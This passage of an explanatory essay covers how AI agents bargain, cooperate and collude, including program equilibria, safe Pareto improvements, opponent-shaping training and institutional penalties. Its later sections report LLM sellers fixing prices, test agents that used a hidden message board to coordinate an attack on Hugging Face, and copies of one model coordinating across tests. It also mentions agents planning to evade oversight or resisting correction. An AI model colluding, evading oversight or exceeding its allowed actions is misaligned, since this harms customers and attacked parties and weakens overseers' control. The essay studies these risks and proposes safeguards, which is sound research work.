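The side with the secret may also gain nothing by revealing it. In the earlier example, suppose B could prove that a fight would cost it only 10. A would lower its demand from 90 to 70, and B would get 30, the same as it expected from fighting. A would get all 20 units saved by avoiding the fight. B would have a reason to provide the proof only if A first agreed to share the savings.

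Disclosure does not address shifting power or rival ideas of fairness. In a later study of civil wars, which Powell cites, Fearon himself observed that both sides usually understand each other well after a few years of fighting, yet some of these wars last much longer. Powell adds the example of Britain, which grew more certain about Hitler's aims in 1939 and went to war because it had concluded it was unwilling to satisfy them.

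### Programs that read each other's code

Unlike states, software agents could show each other how they make decisions. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain his idea with CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two CliqueBots get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 2, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

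CliqueBot is brittle. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A sturdier program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so it can't be exploited.

Two DupocBots will cooperate with each other if they can search far enough for a proof, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement will be true. The system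 can prove this conditional from the code alone, so by the theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length extends this result to real programs, which can only search for proofs up to a certain length.

Other programs run their opponent's code instead of proving things about it. To keep two of them from simulating each other forever, a designer can make each one sometimes cooperate without running a simulation. If each does this in 5 percent of cases, for example, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes this approach as more practical than proofs, but shows that without a shared source of random numbers, such programs cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

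Today's AI agents are far harder to understand than these programs. Nobody can prove how a large neural network will behave in every situation, and an agent would also need evidence that its rival is running the code it was shown. Agents may not need complete access to cooperate, though. In Duclaux and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more, including when they had only partial information.

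Reading each other's code helps agents keep a bargain but doesn't determine which one they choose. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Those outcomes include all three deals proposed in the fairness example. A program that demands 0.75 and can prove it will never accept less is also well equipped to win a commitment race.

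### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers therefore look for ways to make disagreement less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider principals who send representatives to play a game for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the principals can jointly change the representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as under the original instructions, without predicting how the representatives will play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

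*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a simulated war as one example. The two sides bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they simulate the war and honour its result. The rivals in the earlier example, who put A's chance of winning at 0.8 and 0.5, could not find a deal. If each would lose 10 by fighting but only 1 by running a simulation, both gain 9 by their own estimates.

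| If bargaining fails | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Real war | 70 | 40 |
| Simulated war with the same odds | 79 | 49 |

The two sides don't have to agree on the odds, but they do have to keep bargaining as if each would lose 10 should bargaining fail. Otherwise, the less damaging war would make each side bolder. If both agree that one side has a 0.6 chance of winning, reducing each side's loss from 10 to 1 would shrink the range of shares for that side that both would accept from 50–70 to 59–61.

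A surrogate goal works similarly against threats. Suppose a criminal's AI might threaten to wipe a company's database. The company could design its own agent to care slightly more about a worthless file than about the database, and to give in to threats against the file as often as to threats against the database. The criminal's AI would then do better to threaten the file, and the company would lose nothing of value if the AI carried out the threat.

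*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the clearest worked case. Two players, A and B, face a game of chicken in which B can also concede, which gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0. B would never concede. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices at the same time, and let the result determine what they actually do.

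| What they choose | Original payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs under the agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays B 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. In both versions, daring is worthwhile only if the other player's chance of daring is below one sixth. Each player can therefore expect the other to behave as before, and neither is worse off in any of the four cases.

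Sauerberg and Oesterheld also have a method for games without a spare option like B's concession. The players agree that if both write "dare", they will both swerve instead of crashing and then pay an outsider a total of 24. This leaves each with −9, the same as in a real crash, so each has as much reason as before to avoid a double dare. The players sell the right to this payment in advance. An outsider who thinks a double dare has a 1 in 36 chance would pay up to 0.67 for that right. The players share the proceeds, so they gain whatever happens.

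### The limits of safer conflict

A player may worry that agreeing to make any conflict safer will encourage its rival to demand more. As a safeguard, DiGiovanni proposes that the player take part only if the rival's demands would be the same without the agreement. The player would therefore need to know what the rival would have demanded otherwise. It might be able to check this by reading an AI rival's code, whereas with a human negotiator it would have to rely on a promise.

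*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program and does at least as well as if it had accepted the other's demand. For example, if both demand 60 of 100 units, each gets at least 40. The result assumes, among other things, that the agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding version, based on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

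When several safe improvements are available, the players can end up in the same conflict over which to choose, since one may help A more and another may help B more. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested this on randomly generated games. Allowing payments between players made safe improvements available much more often but tended to make choosing among them harder, because payments can move gains from one player to the other.

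All these schemes also work only if the loser accepts the result. An agent that loses a simulated war but could win a real one next year has the same reason to break its word as the rising state in Fearon's model. A simulated war is therefore a better remedy for disagreement about strength or fairness than for a rapid shift in power.

### Whether greater intelligence removes conflict

One reader of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* asked why powerful AI systems would not work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably would, but he worries that earlier AI systems, or the people in charge of them, may first make hasty commitments that rule it out. For instance, a developer might forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval, as a precaution. That rule would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency in which nobody was left to give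 approval.

Greater intelligence should remove some causes of conflict. Fearon notes that leaders may overestimate their armies out of national pride, or misjudge a war because it is too complicated to analyse. More capable agents should make fewer such mistakes, and they may invent better ways to verify each other's claims. But his two main explanations assume rational leaders. In the example of shifting power, B attacks because it correctly predicts what A will do next year. Greater intelligence could also make such shifts larger if it let one system improve itself faster than its rivals.

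The dispute over fairness is harder to judge. Another reader expected smart agents to solve it by making unfair demands unprofitable. Suppose B thinks A deserves 0.5 but A demands 0.618. If B accepts just under 81 percent of the time and otherwise fights, A gets slightly less than 0.5 on average and gains nothing by asking for more. The chance of a fight is then about 19 percent, whereas a fight would be certain if B always refused. DiGiovanni replies that this deters A only if A foresees it. If A has already committed to its demand because it expected B to give in, the 19 percent risk remains.

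The question is unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that a superintelligence could avoid a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might keep a small overlap in demands from escalating into disaster.

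The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the Cuban missile crisis to argue that intelligence is not enough to prevent conflict. The American and Soviet governments both considered nuclear war a catastrophe and still came close to one, and the Center argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have avoided the crisis. This is a thought experiment, and the two leaders did reach a deal. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that intelligence makes a bargain easier to find but doesn't guarantee that both sides will choose the same one. The danger is probably greatest when independently developed systems first meet with a lot at stake and commitments they can no longer change. Systems that have already dealt with each other many times over small matters have had a chance to discover where their standards clash.

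For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks developers may be better placed to solve the problem than the more capable systems they build. A developer that doesn't yet know whether its system would do better under the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has little reason to insist on either, but it already knows a war between the systems would be bad for both sides.

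## How AI systems can be made to cooperate, and when cooperation becomes collusion

Developers can influence how their agents will treat each other before the agents interact. They can reward agents for a joint result, train them to anticipate how others will learn, or leave them selfish and change the rules they operate under. Each method has produced cooperation in at least some experiments. But agents that cooperate with each other may do so at everyone else's expense, as a cartel does.

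### Rewarding agents for a joint result

The simplest way to make agents cooperate is to reward each one for the sum of all the agents' payoffs. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. The total loss is therefore 2 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 4 if neither does. An agent rewarded for the total does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so if both are rewarded this way, neither has a reason to defect.

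If only one of two agents is rewarded for the sum of both payoffs, the other can take advantage. When Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the equilibrium shifted to one in which the agent with the shared reward cooperated and the other defected. Shared reward therefore suits agents that work for the same principal. Rival companies would each need evidence that the other had trained its agents the same way.

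### Learning that anticipates learning

Selfish agents can also learn to cooperate if they play repeatedly, since each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Ordinary reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, often fails to find this solution because it treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents trained this way, which Foerster and colleagues call naive learners, usually end up always defecting.

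Their alternative, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has each agent consider how its behaviour will affect what the other learns next. Suppose a single number describes each agent's behaviour, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2, and their average payoffs are *V*₁ and *V*₂. At each step, agent 1 changes θ₁ in proportion to

naive learner: ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁

LOLA: ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + η(∂*V*₁/∂θ₂)(∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

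The first term is the direct effect of agent 1's behaviour on its own payoff. In the second term, η is the size of agent 2's learning step, ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂ is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes, and the last factor is how much agent 1 can influence the direction of that change.

For example, suppose agent 2 cooperates in a random fraction *y* of rounds. Agent 1 returns the favour in the next round with probability *m*, and never cooperates after a defection. With the payoffs above, the long-run averages are

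*V*₁ = −2 + (2 − *m*)*y*

*V*₂ = −2 + (2*m* − 1)*y*

A naive agent 1 accounts only for the fact that returning favours reduces its payoff by *y* for each unit of *m*, so it lowers *m*. Once *m* falls below one half, cooperating no longer benefits agent 2, and both drift toward constant defection. LOLA adds the term η × (2 − *m*) × 2. If η is one half, this term equals 2 − *m*, which is never less than the loss *y*. Agent 1 therefore raises *m* toward 1, where it always copies agent 2's last move. Agent 2 learns to cooperate in response to this strategy, known as tit-for-tat.

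In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA agents lost an average of 1.06 points per round, while the naive learners lost 1.98. An agent also did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever method its partner used.

However, each LOLA agent assumes that its partner is naive, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong. The paper *COLA* (2022), which tries to remove this inconsistency, calls their behaviour "arrogant" because they expect to influence others without having to adapt themselves. LOLA is also impractical for language models, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of adjustable values in the model.

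Anticipating how others learn can also lead to exploitation. In the example, agent 1 does not have to cooperate every time agent 2 does. If *m* is 0.6, agent 2 still does better by cooperating, and once it always cooperates, agent 1 loses only 0.6 points per round while agent 2 loses 1.8. Game theorists call it extortion when an agent rewards cooperation just enough to sustain it, as agent 1 does here.

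### From small networks to language models

Language models learn from human writing and often start out cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes this tendency. They trained several open models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. The models became greedy in all three games, although nobody had asked them to exploit the other players.

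Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method with a similar aim to LOLA's that needs much less computing power. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent would normally expect. The method scores an action by taking its advantage for the agent and adding its advantage for the partner multiplied by the sum of the agent's recent advantages. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for its partner. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the action scores −0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5, and training makes it more likely. If they add up to −2, it scores −2.5 and becomes less likely. (Both scores leave out the method's weighting factors.) The agent therefore learns to be generous when the game is going well and to withhold cooperation when it is not.

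Models trained this way earned more together in all three games, and greedy agents could not easily exploit them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model without this training, cooperated too readily and was easier to exploit. The method has a practical drawback for rival companies because training requires information about both agents' rewards, although the finished model does not.

Garcia Segura and colleagues show more directly that influencing another agent's learning can help or harm that agent. They trained one copy of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to influence a naive learner over several rounds of the learner's training. The table shows average payoffs per round.

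| Game | Each of two naive learners | Influencing agent | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both agents gained because the same outcome was best for both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the influencing agent took almost everything. The pair cooperated in that game only after the researchers changed the influencing agent's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome.

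The result may be better when both agents can exert influence. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple strategies chosen at random. It was not told which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the opponent's moves. The networks learned to cooperate, but they learned to defect when Weis and colleagues removed the simple strategies or told each network whom it was facing.

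Their explanation is that training against varied opponents teaches a network to adapt within a game, which leaves it open to extortion. To test this, they first trained a new network against a fixed copy of an adaptable one, and the new network learned to extort the copy. They then trained two networks that had learned to extort against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

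This result is promising because the method uses standard training and needs no access to the partner's rewards. Language models already encounter many kinds of behaviour in training, so Weis and colleagues expect the method to scale. But they tested only small networks in one game with two possible moves. It is unclear whether two companies' negotiating agents would push each other toward cooperation or find some other way to exploit each other.

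### Whether AI that ignores others' reactions must be uncooperative

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) argues that the main methods of AI development have the same weakness as naive learners. Developers train models on fixed data, often adjust them using a fixed measure of human approval, and score them on fixed tests. The paper calls this approach solipsistic because it assumes that the world does not depend on what the AI does, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other agents are objects to predict instead of players who respond.

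These assumptions fail once people and other AI systems adapt to the new system. In an example from the paper, restaurant-booking agents learn to secure tables for their users by making phantom bookings. Restaurants respond by overbooking. The agents' success changes the conditions that made phantom bookings useful, and people cannot dine even though tables are empty. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining and expect more capable systems to provoke larger reactions.

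Suppose past data suggest that each phantom booking saves users 3 minutes of waiting, while each overbooked table adds 2 minutes. If every phantom booking leads restaurants to overbook one more table, users still gain 1 minute. If it leads them to overbook two, users lose 1 minute, even though the old data would still make more phantom bookings look worthwhile. The strategy backfires only if each phantom booking leads to more than 1.5 overbooked tables.

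The mathematical version of the argument similarly requires that other actors' reactions harm the AI by more than it gains directly. Reactions can also help the AI. In a stag hunt, for example, if a partner responds to care by being careful too, being careful is more rewarding than past data suggested.

Even when the condition holds, the AI will not necessarily behave uncooperatively. The mathematics shows only that it will perform worse than its training suggested, not that it will harm others or refuse to work with them. An agent whose plans fail might become more aggressive, or it might stop making phantom bookings.

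The experiment by Weis and colleagues is a more direct test. One of their two training methods treats the other agent as part of the environment, just as solipsistic training does, yet it produced cooperation when opponents were varied. Ignoring others' reactions in the learning rule therefore does not make an agent uncooperative. But half the opponents were themselves learning, so the result supports Trivedi and colleagues' advice that developers test AI against opponents that adapt, though it gives less support to the claim in their paper's title.

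Whether collusion counts as cooperation depends on the definition. Simple pricing programs that take no account of each other's learning have learned to keep prices high together. In the ordinary sense of the word, the programs cooperated at their customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues count this as a failure of cooperation, because they define cooperation as the process through which a society reaches good outcomes and avoids bad ones.

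Trivedi and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on a sufficiently capable AI to predict how everyone would react. The first is that predictions change behaviour, and rivals will be modelling the AI while it models them. The second is that people would have no say in the outcome even if the predictions were right. The first reason is weaker for small, reversible decisions, which an AI can test. A booking agent, for example, could try a few phantom bookings and count the overbooked tables. It is stronger for a system that changes many things at once, which would have no earlier case to learn from.

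The paper's title overstates the evidence so far. Ordinary training gives little reason to expect cooperation, and Piche and colleagues found that it can remove existing cooperation.

### Rules, reputations and fines

People often cooperate with strangers because cheating can cause them to lose a deposit, a court case or future customers. AI agents often lack these constraints. In Anthropic's words, they enter markets with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A company can also retrain a badly behaved agent or release it under another name, so a reputation is useful only if it stays attached to the agent or its principal.

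In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player always scores 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating. A contract that makes any defector forfeit a deposit of more than 1 point would make cooperation the best choice for a selfish agent. If the contract's enforcer notices only half the defections, the deposit must exceed 2 points. Reputation works in the same way if the future business a cheater loses is worth more than the gain from cheating.

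Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that AI safety should rely more on institutional rules, because agents that pass safety tests individually may still start colluding once they interact. Their proposed institutions would monitor agents while they work and reward compliance, so nobody would need to know an agent's true goals. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, make a similar argument about resources that agents share, such as computing power and public code.

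In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on two companies run by language models. Both sold the same two products and chose how much of each to produce. Without rules, they often divided the market, with each company dominating one product. The researchers compared this with a written ban on collusion and with a system of monitoring and penalties, in which a program looked for signs of market division and first issued a warning. Fines then started at 35 percent of a round's profit and could rise to 100 percent, and repeat offenders could be suspended. Companies that changed their behaviour could earn relief.

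Each condition had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Penalties worked much better, but the threat of them alone was rarely enough. The system acted against at least one company in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

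The experiment leaves some doubt about how much customers would gain. The monitoring program checked for specialised companies and concentrated markets, and the researchers used the same two signs to score collusion, so the agents may have learned only to look less like a cartel. Profits fell by 16 percent, but the fines may account for some of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and that an experiment with two companies is a narrow test.

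### Who gains when agents cooperate

A cartel counts as successful cooperation if we judge it only by its members' results. In the Cournot example from the second section, production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. Two competing firms each produce 4 units, while two that maximise their joint profit each produce 3.

| | Competing | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 6 |
| Profit of both firms together | 32 | 36 |
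| Buyers' gain (value above the price paid) | 32 | 18 |

The firms gain 4 by cooperating, and their customers lose 14. Shared reward would make this worse, because a developer that rewarded both firms' agents for total profit would train them to form a cartel. Adding the buyers' gain to the reward would remove the reason to restrict output, but a company has no commercial incentive to include it.

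Agents can reach a similar result without being trained to cooperate. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

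Even with no direct way to communicate, the AI sellers matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public price list. Matching alone does not prove collusion, because fierce competition between identical sellers also produces identical prices. The two differ in how far the price stays above cost, which Anthropic's account of this version of the experiment does not report.

A public price list could still support a cartel. Suppose 120 customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, the wholesale price is 10, and three sellers all charge 16. Each sells 40 units and earns 240 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 15 gets every customer and earns 600, but then the others retaliate and nobody makes a profit. Keeping the price at 16 earns a seller more than cutting it if the game lasts at least three more rounds. With eight sellers, each earns only 90 per round at the high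 price, so the game must last at least seven more rounds. More competitors make the cartel harder to sustain, but not impossible.

### Agents that coordinated an attack

Agents can also cooperate against the developer that is testing them. The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 began in cybersecurity tests in which the agents were supposed to work independently. According to Anderson, OpenAI researchers said at a security conference in August that the agents had used a hidden message board to share ways of breaking in. Some called the group a "swarm", and one justified continuing the attack partly on the grounds that its peers were doing it.

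OpenAI believes that training agents as subordinates played an important part. Developers train agents to take on pieces of a larger job from a coordinating agent, and this training rewards them for going along with other agents' plans. An agent with this habit might treat a message from a stranger as a legitimate assignment. This plausibly explains why the agents deferred to each other, but not why they were trying to cheat. Anderson notes that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

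In a milder case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate tests through public code repositories. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subordinate agents too, so both cases are consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but also with a more general tendency of capable agents to use whatever help they find. To distinguish these explanations, a developer could train otherwise identical models with and without subordinate tasks, then compare how often they join an unauthorised group in a closed test.

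Similar teamwork can be valuable when it is authorised. Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, gave them a shared forum and had them review each other's findings. The group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while independent agents using about a quarter as much computing found 21. The two methods were about equally efficient in the parts of the code that the independent agents had been told to search, so teamwork did not make the agents dramatically better at finding flaws. But the grouped agents built tools and learned to specialise, and the two methods found mostly different flaws. A developer that blocked all communication between its agents would lose these benefits.

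### Why preventing conflict can encourage collusion

Many measures that help agents avoid a fight also help them form a cartel.

| Measure | How it reduces conflict | How it can help collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Letting agents talk | They can explain their goals and divide a resource | They can agree on prices or plan to evade oversight |
| Making actions visible | They can check that others are keeping a deal | They can spot and punish a seller that cuts prices |
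| Training agents to give way | They are less likely to sabotage each other | They may join a group's plan instead of doing their own task |
| Making promises enforceable | They can trust a peace agreement | They can trust a price agreement |

Slower detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the sellers in the example learned of price cuts only after three rounds, a cheat could earn 1,800 before the others responded. The three sellers would then need eight rounds instead of three for the high price to be worth keeping. Such a delay protects customers from a cartel, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same kind of monitoring lag makes it harder for AI developers to keep to a safe pace. Programs that can read each other's code would make both price-fixing and safety agreements easier to keep.

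Agents that gave way more easily would have avoided the fight over the shared server, but might have joined the attack on Hugging Face. Making agents more stubborn carries another risk. Anderson warns that an agent too attached to its own task may also resist human correction.

Anthropic found the same tension in how much agents trust each other. In one experiment, a model chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied most often, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. More suspicion would help a model that believes liars, but it would worsen the problem in the hiring experiment described earlier, where groups went wrong because members gave too little weight to a fact that only one of them knew.

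People deal with this by trusting selectively. A court, for example, may doubt a witness who stands to gain from the verdict but protect one who contradicts everyone else. Agents could follow similarly specific rules. A company might let its agents share security flaws with each other, forbid them to discuss prices with competitors, and give a human or a monitoring program access to every permitted channel. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different family of models than the agents they watch, since copies of one model may all go wrong together. Mixing models among the agents themselves is a less promising safeguard, because companies run by different models colluded about as much as those run by the same one in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment.

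No rule can separate good cooperation from collusion based only on how the agents cooperate, because the difference depends on how other people are affected. The same is true of cooperation between developers. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be restricting output together, as a cartel does. The public would gain if this prevented a disaster, but could lose if the agreement mainly protected the leading companies from competition. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values built into institutions for AI agents as long as people bear the consequences. The public has the same reason to want a say in agreements between developers.
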